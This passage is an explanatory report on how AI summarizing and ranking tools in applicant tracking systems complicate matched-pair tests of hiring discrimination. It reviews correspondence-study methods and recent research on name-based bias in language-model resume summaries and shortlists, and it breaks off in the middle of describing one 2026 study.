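# Testing for discrimination when an AI summarizes or ranks applicants and a person decides

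## How an AI comes between the applicant and the person who decides

Employers usually collect job applications in an applicant tracking system, a database that holds each resume and records how far each applicant has got. For a long time recruiters read the applications or searched them for keywords. Many of these systems now include an AI that processes the applications first. The AI is often a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that writes text in response to instructions. It gives each application a summary, a score, a place in a list, or a verdict. A person still chooses whom to interview, but does so with the AI's output on the screen and sometimes looks at little else.

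When one person reads the applications and sends the invitations, a researcher studying hiring discrimination can treat the employer as a single decision maker. When there is an AI step, in which a model summarizes, scores, ranks or recommends applicants before a person decides, an applicant's race or sex can affect the result in more than one place, and the researcher can't tell where from the invitation or rejection alone.

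### One application, step by step

Suppose Claire Baker applies to be a payroll coordinator at a large hospital group that uses Talent Matching, a feature of Greenhouse's applicant tracking system. Greenhouse has published a fairly complete account of how the feature works.

Before Claire applies, a recruiter sets up a "calibration", a weighted list of criteria that covers skills, years of experience, job titles and perhaps an industry. Greenhouse advises choosing four to six key skills. An AI assistant can draft the list from the job posting, and then the recruiter only has to approve it. Greenhouse says the software blocks criteria such as gender and warns the recruiter about skills that could stand in for them.

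Claire may first have to answer a few yes-or-no questions, for instance on her right to work in the country. Employers use these "kill questions" to remove people they could not hire, and a wrong answer ends the application by a fixed rule. (The term appears in the ICO's *Key findings*, part of a 2026 report by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.)

Next, software parses the resume, turning the file into data that other software can use, such as employers, dates, titles and skills. If parsing fails outright, Greenhouse lists the applicant under "Needs manual review". HiredScore, a screening product from Workday, gives her no grade in that case, according to Workday's *FAQ* (2023). Parsing can also introduce errors without visibly failing. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of research on recruitment AI, Zhao and Wei (2026) point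 out that a model can turn a resume into a well-formed record and still get the content wrong.

Greenhouse lists the inputs to its matching step as the resume data, the job posting and whatever the recruiter typed in. The step passes on a category for each applicant, which is strong, good, partial or limited match. The recruiter's table groups applicants by category and orders each group by date of application, so two equally good matches appear in different rows for a reason unrelated to merit.

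The recruiter then looks at the table, which shows Claire's name and category. Clicking her name opens a panel that explains the category by experience, industry and skills, and shows her resume with the matching keywords highlighted. The recruiter can override the category. The software rejects nobody on its own, but it lets the recruiter select many applicants and reject them all at once. If the recruiter moves Claire forward, she is invited to an interview, where AI may be used again. Greenhouse's note-taking feature sends the interview transcript, with the candidate's name and pronouns, to a model that summarizes it.

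Zhao and Wei write the general form of such a system as a chain, q → q̂ → R → F → L (notation slightly simplified). The system turns the employer's request q into a structured list of requirements q̂. It retrieves a pool R of at most K candidates from everyone available, uses explicit rules to cut R down to F, and applies a ranking function to order F as the shortlist L. For each person on L, it then collects evidence on each requirement, marks the requirement as supported, contradicted or unknown, and proposes or takes an action. A mistake early in the chain limits what later steps can correct. If the parser drops Claire's payroll certificate, the matching step cannot count it, and the recruiter will learn of it only by opening the original file.

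### Summary, score, ranking, recommendation

Most products' output falls into four kinds, which give the recruiter rather different views of the applicant.

PageUp's *AI-Generated Candidate Summary* describes a product that summarizes one candidate when a recruiter clicks a button. A model receives the candidate's latest resume and a record of what she did on the employer's careers site, and returns a summary of her skills, experience and education. In its prompt, PageUp tells the model to ignore gender, race and ethnicity. The full resume stays in the candidate's profile, and PageUp warns that the summary may miss key details and should not be the only basis for a hiring decision.

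Later in the hiring process, the hiring manager may in practice have only an AI summary of what an applicant said. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people who recruit in the United States. One of them puts AI summaries of interviews into the candidate's file for the hiring manager. This recruiter said that the transcripts exist but that it is very uncommon for anyone to go back to them.

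A score reduces an application to a grade or a number. According to Workday's *Concept* (2023), HiredScore compares the resume with the job description and gives a letter from A (meets or exceeds the basic requirements) to D (does not meet them). Indeed provides a number from 0 to 100 and a candidate summary. The resume is normally still available, but it may go unread, since a recruiter can filter the list by grade and hide applicants with low grades. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who receives a red, amber or green rating for each candidate, together with all of the candidate's answers. The manager concentrates on the greens, opens some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them.

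Claire's rank depends on who else applies, even if her score doesn't. Hireology's *AI Match*, a feature still in beta, checks each application for the attributes the employer wants, marks each attribute as found, missing or unclear, and moves the candidates with the most matches to the top. Recruiters can also turn any score into a ranking by sorting applicants by it. The recruiter sees an ordered list of names, and how much more they see about Claire depends on how far down the list they get.

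An AI recommendation gives the recruiter a verdict on the candidate. Talent Fit, which the company Employ sells inside three applicant tracking systems, returns a yes or no on whether the candidate suits the job, along with her strengths, some considerations and a list of points to clarify. Lever's *Talent Fit AI Brief* says that the software first strips identifying information from the resume, before the language model receives it. The recruiter still sees identifying information. In Jobvite's *Talent Fit*, the same tool inside another of the three systems, the label appears right next to the candidate's name.

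Real products mix the four. PageUp's *AI Transparency Statement* describes a second tool in which a language model only extracts skills from the resume, a fixed formula computes the match, and the recruiter gets one of five labels and a short narrative. In that tool, a name could change the score only by changing which skills the model extracts. Vivian's *How we use artificial intelligence*, an employer's notice to applicants, describes a tool from the software company Ashby that marks whether each candidate meets set qualifications and does not score or rank candidates.

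The name, then, can reach the model, the recruiter, both or neither. Ashby, like Employ, removes personal information before a resume goes to the model. PageUp's summary tool instead relies on an instruction to the model, which is a weaker safeguard because the model still receives everything in the resume. Greenhouse has a feature that hides identifying details from the people reviewing resumes, but sells it only to customers on its top tier. These are the vendors' own descriptions of how their products are designed, and they don't prove that the designs work.

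### How common the tools are

The best figures from outside the software industry come from SHRM, the American association for human resources (HR) professionals, which surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the organizations surveyed, 39% had AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting, more than in any other area of HR. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% had AI in HR, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. However, SHRM gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another, and it did not weight the answers to represent employers in general.

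Companies that sell to job seekers and employers report higher figures. In a 2026 poll of 1,000 American hiring managers by Resume Genius, a resume-writing business, 79% said that their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, and 35% that their companies used it to screen or rank applications (Bramwell, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*). "Somewhere in hiring" could mean having a chatbot draft the advertisement, so the 35% is more relevant here. It isn't far from SHRM's 27%, though the two surveys asked different people different questions. Large employers use AI more and presumably receive more applications each, so the share of applications that pass through an AI is probably higher than the share of employers that have one.

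British evidence is more limited. Among recruiters who answered the survey in CharityJob's *AI in recruitment* (2026), 30% had used AI in recruitment, up from 16% a year earlier, and initial screening was one of their three main uses. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) draws on evidence from more than 30 employers who volunteered to talk to the regulator. This evidence can't be used to estimate what share of employers use AI tools, but it does show that employers use them mostly for jobs that attract very many applicants, and for graduate and early-career jobs. One company in the ICO's examples receives about 10,000 applications for 100 places.

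None of these surveys counts the four outputs separately. SHRM reports that screening and matching resumes are among the most common uses of AI in recruiting, and the ICO calls suitability scores a common output, so scores and match categories are probably the most common outputs at the screening stage. Surati and colleagues also reviewed the functions of hiring software on the market and found the most features that depend on generative AI at the interview stage, so summaries seem to matter more there.

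### Two applicants with the same resume

Suppose Keisha Baker applies for the same payroll job with a resume identical to Claire's except for the first name. Many American readers will take Claire to be white and Keisha to be Black. Comparing applications that differ only in one such signal is called a matched-pair test.

Claire and Keisha can be treated differently at three points. First, the AI's summary of Claire's resume might open with the payroll system she introduced, while its summary of Keisha's might mention it last or leave it out. Second, the AI could rank the same experience as a "strong match" under one name and a "good match" under the other. Third, a recruiter who has both resumes open, and sees both in the same category, may still favor one applicant.

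Any of these differences could be discrimination, a word with two easily confused meanings. The first is treating people differently because of the group they belong to, as when the recruiter invites Claire and not Keisha because Keisha is Black. The second is applying the same rule to everybody but getting unequal results. Suppose the hospital's calibration gives heavy weight to ten years of unbroken employment. Nobody considers the applicant's sex, yet the rule will turn away more women than men if more women have taken time out to raise children. Vendors who test for bias make a similar distinction. Greenhouse's outside auditor checks "equality of treatment" by varying names and other signals, and "equality of outcome" by comparing results across groups.

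Comparing Claire and Keisha tests for discrimination only in the first sense. Their resumes are identical, so the ten-year rule affects them equally, as does every other criterion that a recruiter or an AI assistant wrote into the calibration. A hospital could treat the two alike and still run a process that excludes one group far more than another.

Even within the first meaning, the final outcome is hard to interpret. Suppose 300 people apply and the recruiter has time to open 30 resumes. If the AI ranks Claire 25th and Keisha 40th, the recruiter reads Claire's resume and invites her, but never opens Keisha's. The recruiter may be fair to all 30 people whose resumes they read, and in that case the whole gap arose in the ranking, even though a person clicked "reject". But the same gap could appear if the AI ranked Claire 25th and Keisha 26th, and the recruiter read both resumes and preferred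 the one with Claire's name on it. The gap could also be due to chance, because a language model can return different output for the same resume. With a design like Talent Fit's, if the software really does remove every trace of the name, the model receives the same text for both women, so a consistent gap has to come from the people who see the label and the name together.

Equal outcomes are no easier to interpret. If the AI ranks Claire 5th and Keisha 12th, the recruiter opens both resumes and may well invite both women, so the difference in ranking doesn't affect the result. If it ranks both around 140th, the recruiter rejects them without opening their resumes, and nobody learns how that recruiter would have treated them after reading. The outcome can also be equal because the AI ranks Keisha lower and a recruiter who distrusts the ranking compensates by favoring her.

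## How matched applications measure discrimination by employers

Researchers were comparing applicants like Claire and Keisha decades before software ranked any. They did this because ordinary data can't show whether an employer discriminates. A labor survey may record education and years of work, but an employer also sees which firms an applicant worked for, how long each job lasted and whether the cover letter has mistakes. If employers hire fewer Black applicants than white applicants with the same years of experience, they may be reacting to race or to something the survey left out.

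One early solution was to send pairs of trained actors, one Black and one white, to apply for the same job with similar life stories. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman criticized these studies in the early 1990s. Two people differ in many ways besides race, however carefully a researcher matches their height, clothes and manner. The actors also know the study's purpose, and an actor who expects discrimination may behave differently in the interview.

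In a correspondence study, researchers send real employers fictitious written applications instead of actors. They count the callbacks, which are positive replies such as an invitation to interview.

### Building, naming and sending the resumes

The best-known correspondence study is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They took real resumes that people in Boston and Chicago had posted on job sites and removed the names and contact details. To keep the resumes from resembling those of actual job seekers nearby, they used the Boston ones in Chicago and the Chicago ones in Boston, replacing the schools and employers with local ones. They sorted the resumes into a stronger and a weaker pool, and widened the difference by adding items such as a certificate or a foreign language to the stronger ones.

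Bertrand and Mullainathan chose first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other on Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records, because many of the people asked did not perceive them that way.

Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 ads in Sunday newspapers for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They sent most employers four resumes by fax, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they randomly gave one resume a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. They set up voicemail numbers for the fictitious applicants and matched each message to the resume that had prompted it.

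An employer who received the same resume twice under different names would notice, so the four resumes had to differ in content, layout and typeface. To keep those differences from biasing the comparison, the researchers assigned names to resumes at random. The same resume went out sometimes as Emily's and sometimes as Lakisha's, so over thousands of applications the differences in content even out. If the replies still differ by more than chance would produce, the names caused the difference.

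Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers 4,870 resumes, half with white-sounding names and half with Black-sounding names. Resumes with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. The gap is 3.2 percentage points, or 50% of the lower rate. At those rates, an applicant with a white-sounding name would need to send about 10 resumes to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black-sounding name would need to send about 15. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a white-sounding name increased callbacks by the same amount as eight more years of experience. Employers who called themselves "Equal Opportunity Employers" in their ads treated applicants with Black-sounding names no better than other employers did.

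### How unevenly large employers discriminate

With four resumes per ad, Bertrand and Mullainathan could estimate average discrimination across employers but learn almost nothing about any one employer. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, designed their study to measure discrimination by individual companies. They picked 108 large American companies, nearly all from the Fortune 500, and aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county. They sent each job up to eight applications, in four pairs a day or two apart. One application in each pair had a distinctively white name and the other had a distinctively Black name. They also randomly varied the applicant's sex, age and a few other characteristics. They began in 2019, paused for the pandemic, and sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs in total, mostly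 using software they wrote for the purpose.

The companies contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names within 30 days. After adjustment for other characteristics, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the Black contact rate. Two decades earlier, the equivalent figure was 50%. The two results are closer in percentage points, and the relative gap is smaller partly because these companies contacted many more applicants overall.

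The gap varied widely across companies. After subtracting the variation that chance would produce, Kline and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies, almost as large as the average gap. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of all the contacts that Black applicants lost, which is about as concentrated as income is among American households. They concluded that 23 of the 108 companies discriminated against Black applicants, using a rule under which at most 5% of flagged companies should be false alarms. They later named and graded the companies, and the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024) summarizes that work.

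On average, the gap between how often men and women heard back was almost zero. But this gap varied across companies more than the racial gap did, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, because some companies favored men and others favored women. A researcher who looked only at the pooled rates would have found no sex discrimination.

### Why most pairs reveal nothing about the gap

The estimate in a correspondence study is a simple subtraction, the callback rate for white names minus the callback rate for Black names. Take the plainest design, in which every employer gets one pair. Suppose that A employers call both applicants, B call only the one with the white name, C call only the one with the Black name, and the rest call neither. With n pairs in all,

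gap = (A + B)/n − (A + C)/n = (B − C)/n

The pairs in which the employer called both applicants (A) cancel in the subtraction, and the pairs in which the employer called neither are not part of it. Both kinds still count toward n, the total number of pairs, so they make the gap smaller as a share of all pairs. Only the pairs with different outcomes provide evidence about which name employers prefer.

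Few employers call back more matched applicants from one group than from the other. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study of 1,323 job ads, nobody got a callback at 1,103, and employers called equal numbers from both groups at another 63. Of the remaining 157 ads, employers called more applicants with white names at 111 and more with Black names at 46.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only this last comparison. If names made no difference, each of the 157 ads would have been as likely to favor one group as the other, like the toss of a coin, and the split should have been somewhere near 78 to 79. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

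(B − C)² / (B + C) = (111 − 46)² / 157 = 26.9

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of 26.9 almost never. (Most of these ads received four resumes and not two, so the example stretches the word "pair", but the reasoning is the same.)

A researcher can also turn the argument around and ask how many pairs a study needs. Call the share of pairs with different outcomes p, and the gap d. Score each pair +1 if only the white-named applicant gets a callback, −1 if only the Black-named one does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap. With no true gap, the standard error of that average is √(p/n). With a true gap of d, it is √((p − d²)/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs d to be as large as 1.96 of the first plus 0.84 of the second. Solving for n gives

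n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²))² / d²

The manual for Stata, a widely used statistics program, gives a more general form of the same formula on its *power pairedproportions* page and credits it to a 1987 paper by Connor.

Suppose that employers favor the white name in 6% of pairs and the Black name in 4%. They then treat the two applicants differently in 10% of pairs, so p = 0.10, and the true gap is 2 points, so d = 0.02. The two square roots are 0.3162 and 0.3156, so the bracket comes to 0.620 + 0.265 = 0.885. Squaring it gives 0.783, and dividing by 0.0004 gives 1,958 pairs, or nearly 4,000 applications.

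The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the gap, d. If d is 1 percentage point instead of 2, the study needs more than 7,800 pairs. The number also grows with p, the share of pairs in which employers treat the two applicants differently. If p is 20% and d is still 2 points, the number doubles to about 3,900, because the extra differences favor each applicant equally often and only add noise. Anything that makes employers' replies more erratic makes discrimination harder to detect, even if it favors neither applicant.

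These numbers also show why a single employer is hard to test. Kline and colleagues sent each company at most 500 pairs. With p at 10%, 500 pairs are enough to detect a gap of about 4 points or more, roughly twice the average gap they found. The formula also assumes that pairs are independent, but four pairs sent to the same job are not, since the same person may well handle all of them.

### What else a name signals

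Resumes rarely state an applicant's race, so researchers signal it with names, which can also suggest other things. Social class is the most studied of these. If employers assume an applicant named "Lakisha" is poor as well as Black, some of the gap may be due to class.

Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this with the birth certificates, which record the mother's education. The names that less educated mothers tended to choose did not get noticeably fewer callbacks. Kline and colleagues ran a similar check with far more data and could not detect any difference in contact rates between first names of the same race and sex.

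These checks are only partly reassuring, because both compare Black names with other Black names. If employers associate all distinctively Black names with a lower class to about the same degree, the checks will find no effect of class even if it accounts for part of the gap. Crabtree et al., in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022), found evidence of such a general association. In five surveys with more than 11,000 respondents in total, Americans tended to assume that people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class.

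Names also differ in how well they signal race. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 Americans which race they associated with various names. Respondents perceived Black names typically chosen by less educated mothers as Black 91.8% of the time, but those favored by the best educated mothers only 59.5% of the time. In New York's birth records, for example, 92% of children named DaQuan and 92% of those named Jabari have Black mothers, but only 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had been to college, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari. Researchers who pick the names that signal race most clearly will therefore tend to pick names that also signal low education, and those who avoid such names get a weaker signal of race.

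Last names matter too, since respondents recognized a Black first name as Black 82.5% of the time when a typically Black last name followed it and 66.5% when a typically white one did. Keisha Baker is therefore a poor choice for a real test. Only 56% of the Keishas in the New York records have Black mothers, and Baker is one of the last names that Bertrand and Mullainathan used for white applicants. Many recruiters might not think she is Black, so a test that used her name could find a small gap even at an employer who discriminates heavily. A weak signal of race may already have affected one study's result. Gaddis describes three studies of similar design, done in many of the same cities at about the same time, that reached quite different conclusions about race. One signaled that applicants were Black only by their last names, and it found no discrimination.

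The gap in a correspondence study is the effect of a particular set of names, not the effect of being Black. Most Black applicants don't have distinctively Black first names. Gaddis found that fewer than one in five Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 were given one. But for someone named Lakisha, it makes little difference whether the employer rejected her because of the race or the class that her name suggested.

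### When employers are less certain about one group

Heckman and Siegelman also raised an objection that applies to paper applications as much as to actors. Matching makes two applicants equal in everything on the resume, but the employer still has to guess at their other qualities and may think these vary more in one group than in the other.

Suppose an employer believes that Black and white applicants with the same resume are equally able on average, but that ability has a standard deviation of 1.5 among the white applicants and 1 among the Black applicants. The employer calls applicants in proportion to their chance of being good enough for the job. If the resume is weak and the job requires ability 2 units above the average for people with that resume, the employer expects about 9% of the white applicants and 2% of the Black applicants to be good enough. If the resume is strong and the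 job requires ability 1 unit below the average, the figures are 75% and 84%. The employer therefore calls white applicants more often when the resumes are weak and Black applicants more often when they are strong. A researcher who sends out resumes of only one quality could find discrimination against either group, or miss it.

In 2012 the economist David Neumark proposed a correction for studies that send resumes of varying quality. The correction assumes that an extra qualification, such as a certificate, adds the same amount to an applicant's ability in either group. In the group where unseen ability varies more, the certificate has less effect on who is good enough, so it should raise callbacks by less. A researcher can therefore compare how strongly callbacks respond to qualifications in the two groups, estimate how much more one group varies than the other, and remove the part of the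 callback gap caused by that difference. When Neumark applied the correction to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, the evidence of discrimination against Black applicants became stronger.

The correction is reliable only if its assumption holds. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that a stronger resume raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. Neumark's method attributes the smaller increase for Black names to greater uncertainty about Black applicants. Employers could equally have paid less attention to a resume once they had seen a Black name, and callback data alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

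For many purposes, matched applications don't need to show why an employer discriminates. An employer who calls Emily and not Lakisha out of uncertainty about Black applicants has still treated them differently because of race. Kline and colleagues say they measure different treatment "however motivated". Not knowing the reason matters more to someone who wants to explain why employers discriminate, or to apply a result from one standard of resume to applicants of another.

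### Callbacks, hires and deception

Correspondence studies measure callbacks, not job offers. Bertrand and Mullainathan listed this first among the weaknesses of their study, and said they could not convert the gap in callbacks into a difference in hiring or pay. Fewer interviews very probably mean fewer offers, and in the older studies with actors, employers were also less likely to hire the minority applicants they had called back. But a correspondence study can't detect an employer who invites applicants fairly and then discriminates at the interview. It also doesn't cover jobs that people get through friends and relatives.

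The employers in these studies never agree to take part, and they spend time on applicants who don't exist. Researchers usually defend this on the grounds that the burden on each employer is small and that employers wouldn't answer honestly if asked directly. Crabtree et al. list as one of the method's advantages that it avoids people's tendency to give answers that make them look good in surveys and interviews.

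In 2019 the economists Judd Kessler, Corinne Low and Colin Sullivan published a method called incentivized resume rating, which avoids the deception used in correspondence studies. The researchers tell employers that the resumes are invented. Employers still have a reason to rate them carefully, because the researchers use the ratings to match them with real job seekers, and careless ratings lead to worse matches. As in correspondence studies, the researchers assign names and qualifications to the resumes at random.

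When employers rate resumes, every resume provides data, whereas five out of six of the ads in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study produced no callback and so no information about the gap. Researchers can also ask employers separately how much they want an applicant and how likely they think the applicant is to accept an offer. Callbacks don't separate the two, since an employer may not call someone who will probably go elsewhere. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) had hiring managers rate resumes this way as part of an "iterated audit", which traces how discrimination in one decision affects a later one.

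The drawback is that the employers know someone is studying them. They may guess that the study is about race and rate more fairly than they normally would. The ratings also come from a person who has agreed to read whole resumes, which isn't how an employer with thousands of applications works.

### The employer as a single decision maker

In a correspondence study, the researcher controls the applications an employer receives and observes only the employer's responses. Kline and colleagues say their results can't identify the practices behind a company's gap. "Systemic" in their title means a pattern across a company's many locations. They did examine hiring platforms as one possible cause. Of their 108 companies, 83 took applications through an outside firm's platform, and some of these platforms screen applicants automatically. The racial gap varied little between platforms, with a standard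 deviation of 0.6 points, and the researchers concluded that the platforms were not an important reason why companies differed. They give the platforms' share of the variation as 0.1%, which looks like an arithmetic error, since their own standard deviations imply about 10%.

The corrected figure is still small, but it measures only how platforms differ from each other. If the software on every platform had marked down Black names by the same amount, the platforms would not have differed, and the penalty would have been part of the average gap. The study also ended in 2021, before large language models were common in hiring.

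According to Bohren and colleagues, a correspondence study measures direct discrimination, which occurs when a decision maker treats two people differently because of their group, although everything else the decision maker can observe about them is the same. This definition fits a manager in 2001 who read four faxed resumes and decided whom to phone. At Claire's hospital, the software may rate two equivalent resumes differently before the recruiter looks at them. In that case, the callback gap would still validly measure how the hospital as a whole treats the names, but not how the recruiter treats two applicants whose files are the same.

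## What changes in an AI summary when only the name changes

A tester with access to the hospital's software can examine it without involving the recruiter. The tester runs Claire's resume through the model, saves the summary, changes the name to Keisha and runs it again. This is a tighter comparison than a correspondence study. Bertrand and Mullainathan had to vary the content and typeface of their resumes because an employer would have noticed duplicates, but a model can process the same resume with a thousand different names.

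The results are harder to compare, however. An employer either calls or doesn't, but two summaries of one person can differ in many ways that don't matter. A language model also often returns different text when it runs twice on an identical input, and this variation will look like an effect of the name unless the tester measures it separately.

### Four kinds of difference

The summary of Claire's resume might mention her payroll certificate while Keisha's leaves it out. Testers look for such omissions by counting how often terms on a list appear in the summaries, but this misses any term not on the list. Programs that check whether a resume supports each sentence of its summary can find invented claims but not omissions, since a summary can leave out the certificate and still be accurate.

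The summary may present the same facts in a different order, which matters because a recruiter in a hurry may read only the first sentence. Comparing word counts won't reveal this change. A tester can label each sentence by topic and compare the positions of the labels, but this would miss a swap between two facts with the same label.

Wording can change too. The same line could be summarized as "ran the monthly payroll" or "helped with the monthly payroll." Testers usually score wording with software that rates how positive a text is, how subjective it is, or how much initiative and control ("agency") it attributes to the person. These programs use word lists or small models, and a single harmless word can change the score.

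A summary may also add a judgment that isn't in the resume, such as that the applicant is an excellent fit. The tester can't check this against the file, but can ask a person, or more cheaply another model, to rate the applicant from each summary. The tester then compares the ratings, which shows only whether the difference between the summaries would affect that particular rater's decision.

### What one model left out of women's care records

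The clearest evidence of one-sided omission comes from social care, not hiring. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used records in which social workers described the needs of 617 older people receiving care from a London local authority. Rickman had a language model rewrite every record for the other sex, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith and "she" became "he". Rickman then discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length, and excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, because the swapped version would not have described a comparable situation.

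Four models then summarized both versions of each record at six length limits, producing almost 30,000 summaries. Two of the models dated from 2019, and the other two, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, were from 2024.

The records used health terms equally often for both sexes, but Gemma's summaries did not. The men's versions contained 15,065 physical health terms and the women's contained 14,391, a difference of about 5%. For mental health terms, the difference was about 8%. Some individual pairs differed more noticeably. One summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 when the person was a man, but only "subsequent health complications" when the same person was a woman. In another pair, the man had a "complex medical history", while the woman was described as a lady living alone in a town house.

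The gap came almost entirely from Gemma omitting illnesses, rather than adding false ones to men's summaries. Rickman checked all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a summary included a diagnosis that was missing from the original record. Llama 3 showed no significant difference between the sexes on any measure.

Rickman also tried three programs that rate how positive a text is, but dropped one because it rated the original records differently depending on the person's sex. The other two both rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than those of men, but their scores across all the summaries were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.09. A more positive summary isn't an advantage here, because councils give care according to need, and a woman whose summary makes her sound well may get less of it.

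Rickman ran the models at their default settings, which produce a different summary each time, and had no identical reruns for comparison. But random variation should not consistently favor one sex across 617 records, and Rickman found a similar pattern in about 400 invented ones. The statistical test on the totals treats every word as a separate observation, although words in the same summary are related, so it makes the result look more certain than it is. Councils may not use Gemma. Rickman's university, LSE, says in its statement *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* that it remains unclear which models they use.

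### Race, sex and typing errors in resumes

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on two tasks that employers give them, choosing which resumes to look at and summarizing resumes. They had a model write 525 resumes in imitation of real ones and took 1,175 more from a public collection. They added first names from four groups (Black women, Black men, white women and white men), with 100 names per group, and always used the last name Williams.

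Six language models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, wrote the summaries. The researchers scored each summary on five measures, which were how easy it was to read, how long it would take, how positive it was, how subjective it was, and whether it put the person in a good light. They compared the scores with a paired t-test. For each resume, they subtracted the score under one name from the score under the other. If names make no difference, these differences should average out to about zero. The test statistic is

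t = d̄ / (s/√n)

where d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of resumes. The researchers counted a "violation" whenever t was too large to put down to chance, after a correction for the number of tests.

Each model went through 80 tests on race and 80 on sex. Violations for sex were at or close to zero. Every model but one had some violations for race, and Mixtral 8x7B had the most, averaging 16.76%, or about 13 of its 80 tests. Smaller models seemed somewhat more prone to them.

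The paper's abstract and introduction describe this fairly, but the discussion section mistakenly treats the highest figure, roughly 20%, as the share of candidates whom the summaries would present less favorably. The 20% is a share of tests, and each test concerns an average over hundreds of resumes. With 525 resumes, an average difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation can be statistically significant before the correction, so a violation may reflect a change that no reader would notice. The count also doesn't show which group fared better. Two of the five measures depend on the number of letters or syllables, and Lakeisha has more of both than Beth, so summaries that repeat the applicant's name could score differently for that reason alone. The paper doesn't mention removing names before scoring.

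Seshadri and her colleagues checked their measures against the opinions of six HR professionals, who read 200 pairs of summaries and chose the one they preferred in each. The names did not vary, but the summaries in each pair were made to differ in, for example, whether they gave figures for the candidate's achievements or whether they stressed the individual's contribution or the team's. Four of the six preferred summaries with figures, and one preferred summaries without them. Three slightly favored stressing individual contribution, and one was strongly against it. All five measures differed significantly between the two kinds of summary.

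The measures respond when somebody rewrites a summary in ways that recruiters care about. This doesn't show that recruiters would care about the presumably smaller differences that come from changing only the name. Recruiters also don't agree on what makes a summary better, so it's hard to say which applicant a given difference would hurt.

The effects on the shortlist were much larger. Seshadri and colleagues used four embedding models, which turn each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Software can then rank resumes by their similarity to the job ad and pass on only the top few. The researchers changed the name on each resume that made the top five and counted how many dropped out. On average, 45.75% did. Even with a shortlist of 100, more than 12% dropped out with every model.

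Unlike the summaries, the shortlists were about equally sensitive to both kinds of swap. Averaged over models and shortlist lengths, 31.78% of the model-written resumes dropped out when the new name suggested a different sex, and 31.66% when it suggested a different race. But about as many dropped out when the researchers replaced each name with another from the same group, for example one white woman's name with another's, so these percentages alone are not evidence of discrimination.

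They also tested changes unrelated to names, either adding ten typing errors to each resume or replacing its line breaks with spaces. Most models were only somewhat less sensitive to these changes than to name changes. The spacing change alone removed about 28% of the model-written resumes on average. With mistral-embed, it removed 72.76% of the top five, more than changing the name did.

The likely reason is that many of these resumes resemble each other and have almost the same similarity score, so any small change reorders them. A resume in the top five can also move down much further than it can move up. The share that drops out therefore measures how fragile the ranking is, and is weak evidence of discrimination unless it depends on the direction of the swap.

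With mistral-embed, 63.28% of men's resumes dropped out of the top five when the researchers gave them a woman's name, compared with 27.93% for the reverse swap. The other three models were more sensitive when a woman's name became a man's. In a separate test, the researchers pooled all four versions of every resume and looked at the top tenth. White men were the largest group for 73% of job ads with mistral-embed. With Cohere's model, white women were the largest group for 48% of ads and Black men for 4%. These leads were often small. Even for Cohere's model, which had the most uneven shortlists, chance could explain the mix for about 93% of individual ads. But the results suggest that switching suppliers could change which group benefits.

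The researchers did not compare summaries between names from the same group. The racial differences in the summaries could therefore partly reflect differences between individual names, as they evidently did in the shortlists.

### Nearly a million summaries, each written twice

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, designed their study to account for variation between runs. They built 1,073 resumes from career paths in an anonymized collection and the US Labor Department's standard descriptions of what people in each occupation do, then paired each resume with three real job ads. They submitted each resume under eight names, one for each combination of sex and four groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian). They tested four models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and the open models Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and ran everything twice, producing 982,656 summaries.

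The models had to write each summary in exactly four sentences. The first three had to describe the applicant's experience using only facts from the resume, and the fourth had to explain how that experience fitted the job. The models were also told to write "the applicant" and "they", and to leave out the name. The first name did not appear in 99.6% of the summaries.

The researchers set the models to pick the most likely next word every time, which should make the output repeatable, but the two runs with the same name often differed. The researchers used this difference as their baseline. A name matters only if changing it alters the summary more than rerunning the same name does.

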